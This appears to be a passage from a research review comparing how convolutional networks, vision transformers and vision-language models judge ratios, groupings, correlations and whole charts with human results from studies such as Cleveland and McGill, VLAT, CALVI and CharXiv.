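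Charts that require comparing two marks gave different results. In the bar and pie task, each chart showed five values, and the network estimated the four smaller ones as shares of the largest. VGG19's error was 1.15 on bars and 1.30 on pies, compared with about 1.04 and 2.05 for Cleveland and McGill's subjects. In the position-length task, which used five arrangements of grouped and stacked bars, average error was between 3.67 and 4.35 for the networks and between 1.40 and 2.72 for people. The networks had their lowest error on an arrangement that requires length judgments and their highest on a position task, although people find the position tasks easier.

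Haehn and colleagues attribute these results to how the networks learn. A trained network estimates a new image's value from similar training images, which works if the images vary little. The position-length task has about 9 × 10¹⁶ possible images, so 60,000 training images cover almost none of them. People, however, can apply a general idea of length to a chart they have never seen.

Tests with small changes to the single marks support this explanation. VGG19 misjudged lengths by about 0.6 points when the lines were as thick as those in training, but by about 10 points when the thickness varied in a way it had not seen. Cui, Chen and colleagues (*Generalization of CNNs on Relational Reasoning with Bar Charts*, 2025) altered standard bar charts step by step and found that networks beat people only when the test charts resembled the training charts.

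Two further experiments suggest that people and networks use different methods. Drawing a frame around each bar to show its maximum height lowered people's log error from 3.93 to 3.34 but did not significantly change the networks' error. In the other experiment, people and networks estimated how many dots had been added to a cloud of 10, 100 or 1,000. People did best with 10 dots and worse than random guessing with 1,000. VGG19 had an error of about 3 percent with 1,000 dots, probably because it added up dark pixels, but failed with 100. Haehn and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not a good model of human graphical perception.

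### Vision transformers

Vision transformers process an image in patches, and many vision-language models use one as their vision encoder. In *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers*, Poonam, Vázquez and Ropinski (2025) trained three vision transformers from scratch on the same kinds of images and evaluated them using the same error measure and the earlier human scores.

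The best of the three, called Swin, averaged 0.95 on single marks. This was worse than VGG19 but far better than the 25 online workers, whose listed scores average 3.78. (The article's text gives the human average as 3.16, but that is the figure its own table shows for the simple network without filters.)

On the position-length task, Swin's error was between 4.71 and 4.76 for every arrangement, the same as random guessing, while people averaged 2.01. Poonam and colleagues see this as a limit of vision transformers, but Swin may not have learned the task. When they gave the simplest of their three transformers smaller patches, its error on this task fell from 5.05 to 2.14, close to the human average, but its error on single marks rose from 2.77 to 4.61.

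The study does not establish a ranking of encodings either, because its two tables of Swin's scores on the nine single marks disagree. In one, length is the easiest and area the hardest, and the rank correlation with Cleveland and McGill's list is 0.34. In the other, shading is the easiest and position on a common scale the hardest, and the correlation is −0.46. Keith-Norambuena cites this study as evidence that human rankings of encodings do not apply to machines. The claim may be right, but the study supports it only weakly because the order changes between the tables.

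### Vision-language models with and without training

*Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with Multimodal LLMs* (Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues, 2025) used Haehn's image generator to test four vision-language models without further training: GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini, and Llama 3.2-Vision. The team also fine-tuned Llama, continuing its training on 5,000 examples per task. Each test set had 55 images.

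Nguyen and colleagues report that both the fine-tuned and the untrained models outperformed people on bars, pies and the position-length task. On bars, fine-tuned Llama's log error was −2.48, compared with 1.04 for people. But the models gave their answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and their errors appear to be on that scale too, while the human errors are in percentage points. If so, even the largest possible model error, 1, would give a log error of log₂(1 + 1/8), or about 0.17, which is still better than the human score.

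Nguyen and colleagues also report average errors, which allow a fairer comparison. On bars, fine-tuned Llama was off by 6 percentage points and the untrained models by 8 to 28, while a human log error of 1.04 corresponds to about 2 points. In the position-length task, the models were off by 17 to 29 points and people typically by about 2.5 to 6.5. People were clearly more accurate on these tasks. The study's ranking of the nine single marks is unreliable for a similar reason, since errors in degrees can't be compared with errors in pixels of area.

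Comparisons between models are still valid. Fine-tuning reduced Llama's average error from 28 points on both bar and pie charts to 6 on bars and 18 on pies. In the position-length task, however, the fine-tuned models did slightly worse than all four models without fine-tuning.

### GPT-4o-mini on seven tasks

The best-known evidence that a vision-language model can resemble people on these tasks comes from Guo and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o-mini without any further training. They used the seven tasks from Heer and Bostock's experiment, which covered pies, bubbles and the five bar arrangements. They took ten values, each about 21 percent larger than the one before, and drew each of the 45 possible pairs in all seven ways, making 315 charts. One marked shape was blue and labelled A, and the other was yellow and labelled B.

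Guo and colleagues asked the usual two questions, which shape was smaller and what percentage it was of the larger one. They varied whether the prompt named the colours and whether it asked for an explanation. They also drew each chart in two more styles, one with every segment coloured and one with no colours, and in some runs they swapped the labels or the colours.

They then ranked the seven tasks by how often the model correctly named the smaller shape, and compared this ranking with the ranking by human error in Heer and Bostock's experiment. The table shows five of the fifteen conditions. The long prompt names the colours and asks for an explanation, and the short prompt does neither. The first results column averages three tasks and the second averages two, while the correlation covers all seven.

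| Condition | Bars on a shared baseline | Stacked segments without one | Pies | Bubbles | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard charts, short prompt | 96% | 72% | 75% | 63% | 0.90 |
| Standard charts, long prompt | 97% | 74% | 91% | 73% | 0.84 |
| Labels A and B swapped, long prompt | 91% | 68% | 87% | 98% | 0.19 |
| Every segment coloured, short prompt | 75% | 56% | 62% | 62% | 0.18 |
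| No colours, short prompt | 47% | 53% | 38% | 44% | 0.19 |

With standard charts, the correlation was between 0.73 and 0.90 for all four prompts, so the match held across different wordings, but it depended on the colours. When every segment had a colour, the model had more trouble and its order no longer resembled people's. Without colours, its accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which is chance level, even though the bars, slices and circles were the same size as before.

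Swapping the labels lowered overall accuracy only from 87 to 85 percent, but the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.19. Bubble charts, the hardest type for people, became one of the model's easiest. The letter on a circle has nothing to do with the circle's area, so the model's earlier order of difficulty must have come partly from a bias toward one label or position.

With the original colours, the model was also more accurate when the marked shapes did not touch. In standard stacked bars, it was right 73 percent of the time when the two segments were adjacent and 84 percent when another segment separated them. In pies, it was right 76 percent of the time for adjacent slices and about 91 percent for separated ones. When Guo and colleagues swapped the colours, the difference disappeared for bars, and the model did better on adjacent slices in pies. They had no human results for the swapped colours.

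Even the best correlation compares two different abilities. The model's order is based on naming the smaller shape, which people almost never get wrong, while the human order is based on estimating percentages. When the model estimated percentages, Guo and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in its accuracy between the seven tasks, whereas people's accuracy clearly differed.

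The order is also less certain than a correlation of 0.90 suggests. Each task had 45 charts, so accuracies between 60 and 80 percent have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The results clearly separate bars on a shared baseline from the other charts, but they don't reliably rank stacked segments, pies and bubbles.

### The order changes with the task

The experiments so far involve judging ratios or single values, but an overseer also looks for the highest bar or an unusual month. In *EncQA*, Mukherjee and Ren (2025) built a test to cover such different tasks, with 2,250 questions on 2,076 charts that combine six encodings with eight tasks. They avoided charts with printed values. They found that a model could answer 81 percent of the questions in ChartQA, a widely used test, just by reading text in the image.

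They tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, and counted a number as correct if it was within 5 percent of the true value. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on five of the tasks.

| Task | Position | Length | Area | Colour lightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a value | 54% | 38% | 20% | 16% |
| Find the largest or smallest mark | 93% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Find the outlier | 88% | 96% | 85% | 98% |
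| Say which of two charts has the higher average | 70% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Say whether two sets of values are correlated | 96% | 51% | 75% | 70% |

Only the first row follows the human list. Colour comes last in that row, where GPT-4o has to read a value, but first or joint first in the next three. Part of the reason is that the model needs a legend to read a value from an area or a shade, but can find the darkest circle without one. Larger models did not reliably do better, and asking a model to reason step by step helped mainly on tasks that involved counting or averaging.

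No people took the EncQA test, but other research suggests that people's order of encodings also changes with the task. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave 105 people four tasks with simple marks and no axes. People estimated lengths accurately but were only moderately good at spotting a mark of a different length in a display shown for a tenth of a second. Area was among the worst encodings for estimates and the best for spotting, although other cues in the images may have helped. A model whose order changes with the task is therefore not necessarily different from people, and its order should be compared with people's order on the same task rather than with the 1984 list by default.

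Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, tried to isolate the encodings more strictly. They drew each of 1,000 small data sets as 14 types of chart and asked ten kinds of question about each chart, giving the models instructions for reading the unusual ones. On charts that showed values by only one property, GPT-4o answered 41.2 percent of questions correctly with position, 22.6 percent with area, 21.1 percent with colour and 17.6 percent with length. Three other models also did best with position and worst with length.

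Models judge length less accurately here than in EncQA, where it ranks second for reading values. This is probably because EncQA's length charts are ordinary bar charts, in which the end of the bar also marks a position on an axis. Zhang and colleagues removed that position cue. But when they added position to length, GPT-4o reached only 22.9 percent accuracy, compared with 53.4 percent on ordinary bars, which also vary in area. Adding area to charts that used position alone lowered its accuracy from 41.2 to 24.4 percent. If the model had a stable ability to judge position, these changes should have mattered much less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned familiar kinds of charts rather than the encodings that make up charts.

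Printed numbers hid much of this weakness. When Zhang's team removed them from ordinary bar charts, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85.0 to 53.4 percent. In a separate check of 100 bar charts without printed values, the open model InternVL2 relied on the right parts of the image in 86 but gave a wrong value for 34 of those.

### Matching orders and matching errors

The table compares the orders for the encodings that most of the studies share. The years show when the models were released, and all of the models are old by the standards of late 2026.

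| Reader | Task | Order, most accurate first |
|---|---|---|
| People, Cleveland and McGill's 1984 list | proposed order | position; length and angle; area; shading |
| People, *An experiment in graphical perception* | basic judgments | position; length; angle; area |
| 25 online workers, Haehn and colleagues | single marks | angle; position; length; area; shading |
| VGG19 (2014) | single marks | area; length; position; shading; angle |
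| Xception (2017) | single marks | position; length; area; angle; shading |
| Swin (2021), first table | single marks | length; angle; shading; position; area |
| Swin (2021), second table | single marks | shading; angle; length; area; position |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024), best match | which shape is smaller | position; angle; length; area |
| GPT-4o (2024), Mukherjee and Ren | reading a value | position; length; area; colour |
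| GPT-4o (2024), Zhang and colleagues | ten tasks, one encoding at a time | position; area; colour; length |

Position ranks first for people in most tests, and for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in the tests listed here. There is little agreement on the order of the rest, even between two tests of the same model. The online workers' ranking does not exactly match the 1984 list. Their scores for angle, position and length are within about 0.2 of each other, which is less than the variation between individual workers.

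Chart types can rank in the same order by accuracy for a model as for people, even if the model's errors are much larger. Suppose people misjudge bars by 2 points on average, pies by 4 and bubbles by 6, and a model misjudges them by 10, 20 and 30. The order is the same, but the model's errors are five times as large. Even if the averages were equal, the model and people could make their errors on different charts. Detecting that would require a chart-by-chart comparison, and the studies of ratio judgments described here compare only averages for whole chart types.

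Training on the tasks doesn't solve this problem, because it rewards the true answer and would penalise a network that underestimated some lengths and angles as people do. VGG19 became more accurate than people on single marks, but a change in line thickness made it less accurate. The large gap between bars and pies that Llama showed after fine-tuning may reflect which images were easier to learn from 5,000 examples. A researcher who wants a model to predict human errors would need to train it, or at least test it, on human answers.

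No published study appears to have tested vision-language models released in 2026 on the classic ratio tasks. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models that year on how they group marks rather than how they judge ratios. The absolute errors reported for older models are probably out of date, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash already located single points almost perfectly in the study by Tartaglini and colleagues. It is unknown whether newer models still lose accuracy when a chart's colours or labels change. Testing them on Guo's 315 standard charts would be an easy way to check, and Heer and Bostock's results already provide human data for comparison.

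## Seeing groups, clusters and averages

In ratio experiments, readers compare two marks, but an overseer often looks at many marks at once. The bank's report might include a scatterplot with one dot per branch. She may notice that the red dots form a group, that two branches lie far from the rest, or that rejections rise with the number of applications, without reading a single value. Psychologists use the term ensemble perception for this quick impression of a whole set, such as the average size of its marks. They call the rules by which people group separate marks Gestalt principles. Two are especially important for charts: people tend to group marks that look alike and marks that are close together.

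### Closeness and the comparisons people make

In *Visual Arrangements of Bar Charts Influence Comparisons in Viewer Takeaways*, Xiong, Setlur and colleagues (2021) tested whether moving bars closer together changes what people notice. They drew small data sets, such as the sales of two ice-cream flavours in three markets, in four arrangements. Seventy-four people each saw eight charts, wrote two takeaways per chart and marked the bars they were referring to. The takeaways contained 1,100 comparisons.

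The most common comparison, at 28 percent, was between the two flavours in the same market. The arrangement of the bars affected many of the other comparisons. When the two bars for each market stood side by side, people more often compared whole markets. When each flavour had its own panel, they more often compared one bar with the others in that panel. Even visualization experts find these effects hard to predict. Xiong and colleagues asked experts which arrangement they would use to encourage each of five comparisons, and their choices matched the participants' behaviour for only two.

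*How Aligned are Human Chart Takeaways and LLM Predictions?* (Wang, Hoffswell and colleagues, 2024) tested models from 2023 on the same prediction task. In the first set-up, GPT-4 received the code that draws each chart and wrote 30 takeaways as if it were 30 people. In the second, GPT-4V received the code, the image and an example chart with human takeaways. Between 22 and 53 percent of the model's takeaways in the first set-up would have had to switch to a different kind of comparison to match the human mix. In the second, the share was between 21 and 38 percent.

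The models mostly predicted comparisons that are common in every arrangement and missed those that a particular arrangement encourages. GPT-4's predictions also depended heavily on the subject and data of the chart. Between two charts with the same arrangement, its mix of comparisons differed by 43 to 63 percent, while the human mix differed by 10 to 35 percent. GPT-4 saw no image, so poor vision can't explain its result. The second test is fairer, and in it the example helped in three of the four arrangements.

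Models might group nearby marks because of attention, the operation that combines information from different image patches. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) suggests that attention gives more weight to patches with similar vectors and, in many models, to patches that are close together. This is a hypothesis, and it doesn't establish that models group the same marks as people do.

### Forty-five models and four grouping tasks

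The broadest comparison of grouping in people and models is a study by Athreya and Malladi, published in August 2026. They gave models original or redrawn images from earlier experiments and compared the models' answers with those people had given in the experiments, without collecting new human data.

| Task | Images | Human data for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a black silhouette, from 16 options | 80 | answers from ten observers on every image |
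| Pick the odd one out of three coloured marks | 120 | colour similarity judgments from 20 online workers |
| Count the colours in a scatterplot | 40 | a published limit of about 6 to 12 colours |
| Pick the odd one out of three photographed objects | 500 | the most common human choice |

The silhouettes test closure, the ability to recognise a whole from incomplete information, and the other three tasks test grouping by similarity. The 45 models are 23 closed commercial vision-language models, 7 small open ones and 15 vision encoders. Encoders output vectors rather than words, so Athreya and Malladi derived answers from the vectors. In a set of three objects, for instance, they paired the two with the most similar vectors and treated the third as the odd one out.

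The ten observers named 71.9 percent of the silhouettes correctly on average, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Only four of those 34 also reached the mean error consistency between people, a kappa of 0.489: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4-Pro (0.493). The median kappa of the other 30 was about 78 percent of the human mean.

Higher accuracy limits the kappa a model can reach, but accuracy doesn't explain most of these differences. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 both named 81.2 percent of the silhouettes correctly, yet their kappas were 0.460 and 0.329. Newer models were not reliably closer to people, since Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both scored well below Claude Opus 4.6.

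The number of models that reached the human level is uncertain. Four more scored between 0.470 and 0.482, and with only 80 images, differences this small could easily be chance. People also varied widely, with kappas from 0.150 to 0.812 for different pairs of observers. To check whether comparing the models with the whole panel instead of one person at a time gave them an advantage, Athreya and Malladi compared each observer with the other nine in the same way. The average was almost unchanged at 0.487, and the most typical observer scored 0.616. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore falls within the human range.

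The table shows results for eight of the models on all four tasks. The human figure for objects is how often people's most common choice stays the same when the test is repeated.

| Reader | Silhouettes correct | Error consistency on silhouettes | Odd colour, agreement with people | Colours counted correctly | Odd object, agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 | – | – | 86.3% |
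| Always the same answer | 6.3% | 0 | 35% | – | 39% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 | 76.7% | 75.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 | 73.5% | 71.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 | 45.0% | 57.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 54.2% | 27.5% | 40.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 | 70.8% | 70.0% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.8% | 0.441 | 32.5% | 0.0% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.436 | 31.9% | 47.5% | 41.3% |
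| LLaVA-1.5-7B (open) | 70.0% | 0.452 | 35.0% | 12.5% | 32.2% |

A model that resembled people on one task often did not on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most human-like errors on silhouettes but agreed with people on only about half of the colour sets. Across all 45 models, rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

Vision encoders did much better than the seven open vision-language models, none of which beat guessing on objects and only three of which did on colours. The encoder CLIP agreed with people on 50.8 percent of the colour sets, while LLaVA-1.5, which is built on a CLIP encoder, did no better than guessing. This fits the earlier evidence that information in the encoder is often missing from the model's answer. Among encoders, those trained on images without labels or captions matched people best on colours, and those trained on images with captions matched them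 best on objects.

People have trouble telling groups apart by colour once a chart has more than about 6 to 12 groups, so a human-like model's accuracy should drop in that range. No model family's accuracy followed this pattern. A model without this limit could help an overseer read a crowded chart, but it would be a poor guide to whether the chart has too many colours for her.

Some of the low scores may come from how Athreya and Malladi scored the answers. On the counting and odd-one-out tasks, a program took the first whole number in each response as the answer, so a model that wrote a numbered list of colours before giving its total would be marked as having answered 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 40 counting questions, including one about a plot with only two colours, which suggests this kind of problem. The silhouette scores don't depend on extracting a number from the response, so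 this problem doesn't affect them.

The 120 sets in the colour task are every combination of three colours from a palette of ten, and Athreya and Malladi worked out the human choice for each from the similarity judgments. Some sets may have no clear odd one out, so without a human ceiling it is hard to tell how far GPT-5.4-Pro's 76.7 percent is from the best possible score.

The main limitation for chart reading is that the error-consistency result comes entirely from silhouettes of things like bears and trucks. The two chart-related tasks used isolated colour marks and plain fields of dots, and neither had human answers to individual images, which the same analysis requires. Athreya and Malladi used such simple images because adding axes or a legend would have made the human data invalid. Their study shows that accuracy is a poor guide to human-like errors, but it can't show whether models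 and people group marks differently in a complete chart.

### Clusters and outliers in scatterplots

In *Benchmark It Yourself (BIY)*, Palmeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2025) tested how models group points by position. They drew each of 115 data sets in 15 designs, for a total of 1,725 scatterplots, and asked ten models from OpenAI and Google to count and locate the clusters and outliers.

The models counted well when the prompt included several solved examples. OpenAI's o3 counted clusters correctly in 74 percent of plots without examples and 97 percent with them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 55 to 90 percent on outliers. The examples may have taught the models the benchmark's definitions more than they improved their vision. In plots of random dots, for instance, the expected number of clusters was zero, but a reader could reasonably see one large cluster. Without examples, GPT-4o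 gave the expected answer for under 1 percent of these plots.

Locating the groups was much harder. The team counted a cluster as found only if the overlap between the model's box and the true box was at least 75 percent of the total area the two boxes covered. No model found more than 20 percent of the clusters on average. The best result for outliers was 65 percent, with an allowed error of 10 pixels. On average, the number of clusters a model counted matched the number it located in only 61 percent of plots. So an overseer can't assume that a model that gives a correct count has identified the right points.

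Chart design had a small effect. Averaged over models and prompts, accuracy on cluster counting was 67 percent with the default design and 62 percent when the dots had random colours or the chart was very wide. Palmeiro and colleagues conclude that chart design is a secondary factor for models. Random colours would probably hinder people more, because grouping the dots by colour would conflict with grouping them by closeness, but no people took the test. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran without its reasoning mode.

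### Recognising what kind of chart it is

After grouping the marks, a reader also has to recognise what they form, such as a set of bars or a network. In *Do Vision-Language Models See Visualizations Like Humans?*, Gyarmati, Klaffenböck and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on this task with 305 figures from visualization research papers. They compared the models' answers with existing expert labels for each figure's purpose, visual encoding and number of dimensions. The models received the figures and written definitions of the categories, but no example images.

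The models usually recognised a figure's purpose, for example whether it was a schematic or a data visualization, and whether it was two-dimensional. They were moderately good at recognising bars, lines and points, but often mislabelled grids, network diagrams and glyphs (small symbols that each show several values). Larger models were not consistently better.

The models could decline to assign a label but rarely did. Where the experts had deliberately left a figure's purpose blank, 7 of the 13 models always assigned one. If an overseer asks a model to criticise a chart and it mistakes a line chart for a bar chart, it will give useless advice without showing any doubt.

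The models tended to struggle with figures that the experts had rated as hard to label. But they also mislabelled many of the easy ones, so their errors did not match the experts'. Gyarmati and colleagues call this a perceptual gap. Some of it may arise because specialists developed the categories while studying such figures, whereas the models had only short definitions.

### Judging correlation

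Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect upward line. Rensink and Baldridge (2010), in *The Perception of Correlation in Scatterplots*, measured how well people see it. They showed 20 observers pairs of scatterplots with 100 points each and asked which was more strongly correlated. The difference became smaller after each correct answer and larger after each mistake, until the observer was right 75 percent of the time. Researchers call the difference at that point the just noticeable difference, or JND. It followed a simple rule:

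JND = 0.24 × (1.10 − r)

When the average correlation of the two plots, r, is around 0.3, their correlations must differ by about 0.19 for people to tell them apart reliably, but only by about 0.07 when r is around 0.8. Rensink (2016), in *The nature of correlation perception in scatterplots*, again found a straight-line relation of this kind.

In a second task, observers adjusted a plot until its correlation looked halfway between those of two others. From these settings, Rensink and Baldridge derived a formula for perceived correlation:

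perceived correlation = ln(1 − 0.875r) / ln(1 − 0.875)

People looking at a scatterplot perceive a true correlation of 0.5 as only 0.28, and a correlation of about 0.74 looks halfway between none and perfect to them. An overseer who judges a scatterplot by eye may therefore dismiss a moderate relationship, such as one between an applicant's age and the chance of rejection.

A simple program can reproduce part of this behaviour. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reduced each scatterplot to about 1,000 statistics describing the image's edges at different angles and scales. They trained a linear classifier to tell from these statistics which of two plots had the higher correlation. Although it was trained without human answers, its JNDs fell within or very close to the margins of error of the human results at all six correlations tested, from 0.3 to 0.8.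 It reproduced the human average but not the variation between people.

Reda and colleagues take this as evidence that people judge correlation from the overall image and don't need to decode the position of each point. They also argue that researchers should model charts as images instead of running more experiments on encodings. One task on scatterplots without axes is limited support for such a broad conclusion.

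Geometry may explain much of the match. For normally distributed data with equal spread in both directions, the width of the cloud of points divided by its length is √((1 − r)/(1 + r)). This ratio falls by 11 percent when the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and by 31 percent when it rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Any reader that relies on the shape of the cloud should therefore find differences between high correlations easier to see. Human-like JNDs in a vision-language model would be weak evidence, on their own, that it used a human-like process. It would be a more distinctive similarity if the model underestimated moderate correlations by as much as people do.

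### Averages, and the biases still untested in models

People can quickly estimate the average of many marks, but they give some marks too much weight and can give others too little. *The Whole Warps the Parts* (Corbett and Anthony, 2026) reviews several of these biases. In scatterplots, larger or darker marks pull the perceived average towards them. In line charts, the most variable parts pull the average towards them, and outliers can get too little weight.

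Surrounding marks can also change how people see a single mark. Corbett and Anthony briefly showed 47 people a grid of nine circles. One circle was always the same size, and the other eight were smaller or larger on average. When people knew which circle to judge, it tended to look smaller among large circles and larger among small ones. When they didn't know, and only had to say whether a circle of a certain size had appeared, their answers shifted towards the group's average. The same pattern appeared in charts of company valuations and votes. Highlighting one branch's bubble in the bank's report could therefore exaggerate how unusual it is, while leaving it unmarked could make it seem more typical.

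Bar charts of averages cause another error, which the psychologists George Newman and Brian Scholl identified in 2012. If a bar shows that applications take 40 minutes on average, people tend to consider a time of 35 minutes more likely than 45 because it lies inside the bar, even though both are equally far from the average. *The Uniformity Fallacy* reports experiments in which people drew the data they imagined behind such a chart. One in three assumed that the values were spread about evenly over their range. One in five treated the average as the outer limit of the data, a mistake that would lead an overseer to conclude that hardly any application takes longer than 40 minutes.

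Researchers have tested models for only some human biases and limits, including the effect of bar layout, the limit on colours and the Watanabe illusion. Nguyen and colleagues also tested older models on Weber's law, under which the smallest change people notice grows in proportion to the starting amount. Others have begun to study number perception (*NumerosityVLM*, 2026) and network diagrams (*Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles*, 2025).

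No published study appears to have tested whether vision-language models show the human pattern in correlation judgments, the pull of large or dark marks on averages, the influence of surrounding marks on the reading of a single value, or the bias towards values inside a bar. Some studies have asked models for correlations and averages, but they scored the answers only for accuracy. For example, GPT-5 often got averages wrong in the experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues, but that doesn't show whether it shares any of these biases.

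The bias towards values inside a bar would be easy to test. A researcher could show a model the chart of processing times and ask whether 35 or 45 minutes is more likely, then repeat the question with a bar that hangs down from the top of the chart to 40. A model with the human bias should choose 35 the first time and 45 the second. A model that has only learned the statistical rule might answer this direct question correctly but still call 40 minutes the maximum in a summary, so the researcher would also need to check its summaries.

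## Answering questions about whole charts

Judging a ratio, spotting a cluster and estimating an average are separate skills, and an overseer often needs several at once. To see which branch has improved most since January, she has to read the legend, find two bars for each branch, read their values off the axis and subtract. Psychologists and visualization researchers measure this combined ability with visualization literacy tests, sets of charts with questions. AI developers measure their models with larger sets of the same kind, called benchmarks. Benchmark scores have risen steeply since 2024, but few researchers have studied whether models and people get the same questions wrong.

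### VLAT and CALVI

VLAT, the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, dates from 2016 and has 53 questions on 12 charts, each of a different type. One is a stacked bar chart of hotel room service costs in different cities. To answer a question about the sandwich's approximate share of Seattle's total, the reader has to find Seattle's bar, use the legend to pick out the sandwich segment, and compare its length with the whole bar. The last step is a ratio judgment of the kind Cleveland and McGill studied, but being good at it won't help a reader who has picked the wrong segment. All the questions are multiple choice, including 16 that are true or false, so a reader who guesses every time gets about a third right.

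CALVI, the Critical Thinking Assessment for Literacy in Visualizations, followed in 2023. Of its 60 questions, 15 are about ordinary charts and 45 are about misleading designs, which show correct data in a way that is easy to misread. One misleading design is an axis that runs in an unusual direction. For the bank, the question could be whether wrongful rejections rose or fell, with a chart whose line slopes down from January to December on a vertical axis with 0 at the top and 50 at the bottom. They rose, but a reader who looks only at the slope will answer that they fell.

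### People and models on the same 851 questions

*CHART-6* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' answers with people's on 851 questions from VLAT, CALVI and four other sets. The best model was GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images, which was tested in April and May 2024. The other seven were open models with 0.3 to 34 billion parameters. All eight are long out of date, so their accuracy is mainly of historical interest. The comparison of errors still matters because there seems to be no similar study of newer models.

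GGR, the shortest of the four other tests, has 13 questions on simple charts and counts a number as correct only if it is exact. HOLF and HOLF-Multi ask about values, comparisons and trends in charts drawn from the same eight data sets. ChartQA-Human is a sample of 125 questions from the ChartQA benchmark. The last three tests accept answers within 5 percent of the true value.

Every model answered each question ten times. Verma and colleagues calculated the share of a model's answers that were right on each question and the share of people who got it right, then correlated the two shares across questions. They used the corrected split-half reliability of people's answers as the human ceiling.

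| Test | Questions | People | GPT-4V's accuracy relative to people's | Correlation between GPT-4V and people | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGR | 13 | 1,135 | 58 points lower | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| VLAT | 53 | the same 1,135 | 12 points lower | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CALVI | 60 | 497 | 37 points lower | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| HOLF | 384 | 531 | – | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| HOLF-Multi | 216 | 1,743 | 14 points lower | 0.55 | 0.99 |
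| ChartQA-Human | 125 | 50 | 26 points lower | 0.34 | 0.89 |

The article reports the same accuracy gap, with the same margins of error, for HOLF and CALVI. This is probably a copying mistake, so the table omits the HOLF figure.

The table also counts unusable answers as wrong. The models often ignored the requested format, and the largest open model gave a usable answer only 32 percent of the time. When Verma and colleagues left out the unusable answers, GPT-4V's gap on ChartQA-Human shrank from 26 points to 6. The larger gap is more relevant to the bank, which can't use a reply that contains no number, but the smaller one is a fairer measure of vision, because a reply in the wrong format is not evidence that a model sees poorly.

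VLAT gives the clearest example of similar accuracy with different errors. GPT-4V scored 12 points below people, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true difference could be zero. Its pattern of right and wrong answers correlated with people's at only 0.38, while two halves of the human group agreed almost perfectly with each other. No model came close to the level of agreement between people on any of the six tests, even when only usable answers counted. The highest correlation was 0.63, for GPT-4V on HOLF-Multi.

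Most of the ceilings are close to 1 because many people answered each question. All 1,135 participants took the full VLAT. On HOLF and ChartQA-Human, where the ceiling is 0.89, each question had only 10 or 11 human answers.

A ceiling based on crowds is also a very demanding standard for a single reader, because the share of people who get a question right can take any value, while one reader's answer is either right or wrong. If those shares were spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent across the questions, and a person's chance of getting each question right equalled the share, that person's answers would correlate with the shares at only about 0.33. With shares spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the correlation would be about 0.58. GPT-4V is in nearly the same position, because a model set to vary its answers little will often get a question right all ten times or wrong all ten times.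 Its correlation of 0.38 on VLAT therefore shows that it was a poor stand-in for the human average, but not that it was less typical than an individual person. Athreya and Malladi addressed this problem for their silhouettes by comparing each observer with the rest of the panel. The VLAT data would allow the same check.

GPT-4V's results looked more like people's when the questions were grouped by task. Verma and colleagues sorted the questions into three kinds of task: finding a value, doing arithmetic with several values, and drawing statistical conclusions, such as judging a trend. People did better than GPT-4V on all three, but both did better on the same kinds of task, with a correlation of 0.94. That figure comes from at most six data points (three tasks and two answer formats). When the questions were grouped by chart type, the correlation was 0.40 and not statistically significant.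 People were more accurate on most chart types, but GPT-4V did better on multiple-choice questions about stacked area and bubble charts and on pie chart questions that required a number.

A result from CALVI shows how a weak model can match people. Pix2Struct, with 0.3 billion parameters, was the most accurate model when only usable answers counted. It scored within 1 point of people on the misleading charts but 42 points below them on the ordinary ones. The misleading charts are designed so that many people fail, so the small gap probably reflects people's low scores more than the model's skill. The similar scores don't mean that the model fell for the same tricks.

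### CharXiv, before and after new questions

CharXiv, a benchmark from 2024, contains 2,323 charts from research papers. Some of its questions ask for basic elements such as axis labels, and others require reasoning across several parts of a chart. On the reasoning questions, people scored 80.5 percent, GPT-4o 47.1 percent and the best open model 29.2 percent.

Models passed the human score within two years. The Claude figures in the table are Anthropic's, as reported in two third-party summaries, *Claude Opus 4.6* and a page on jc-aiwiki.

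| Reader | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| People (2024) | 80.5% | – |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 61.5% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 86.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 80.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 88.9% | 93.5% |

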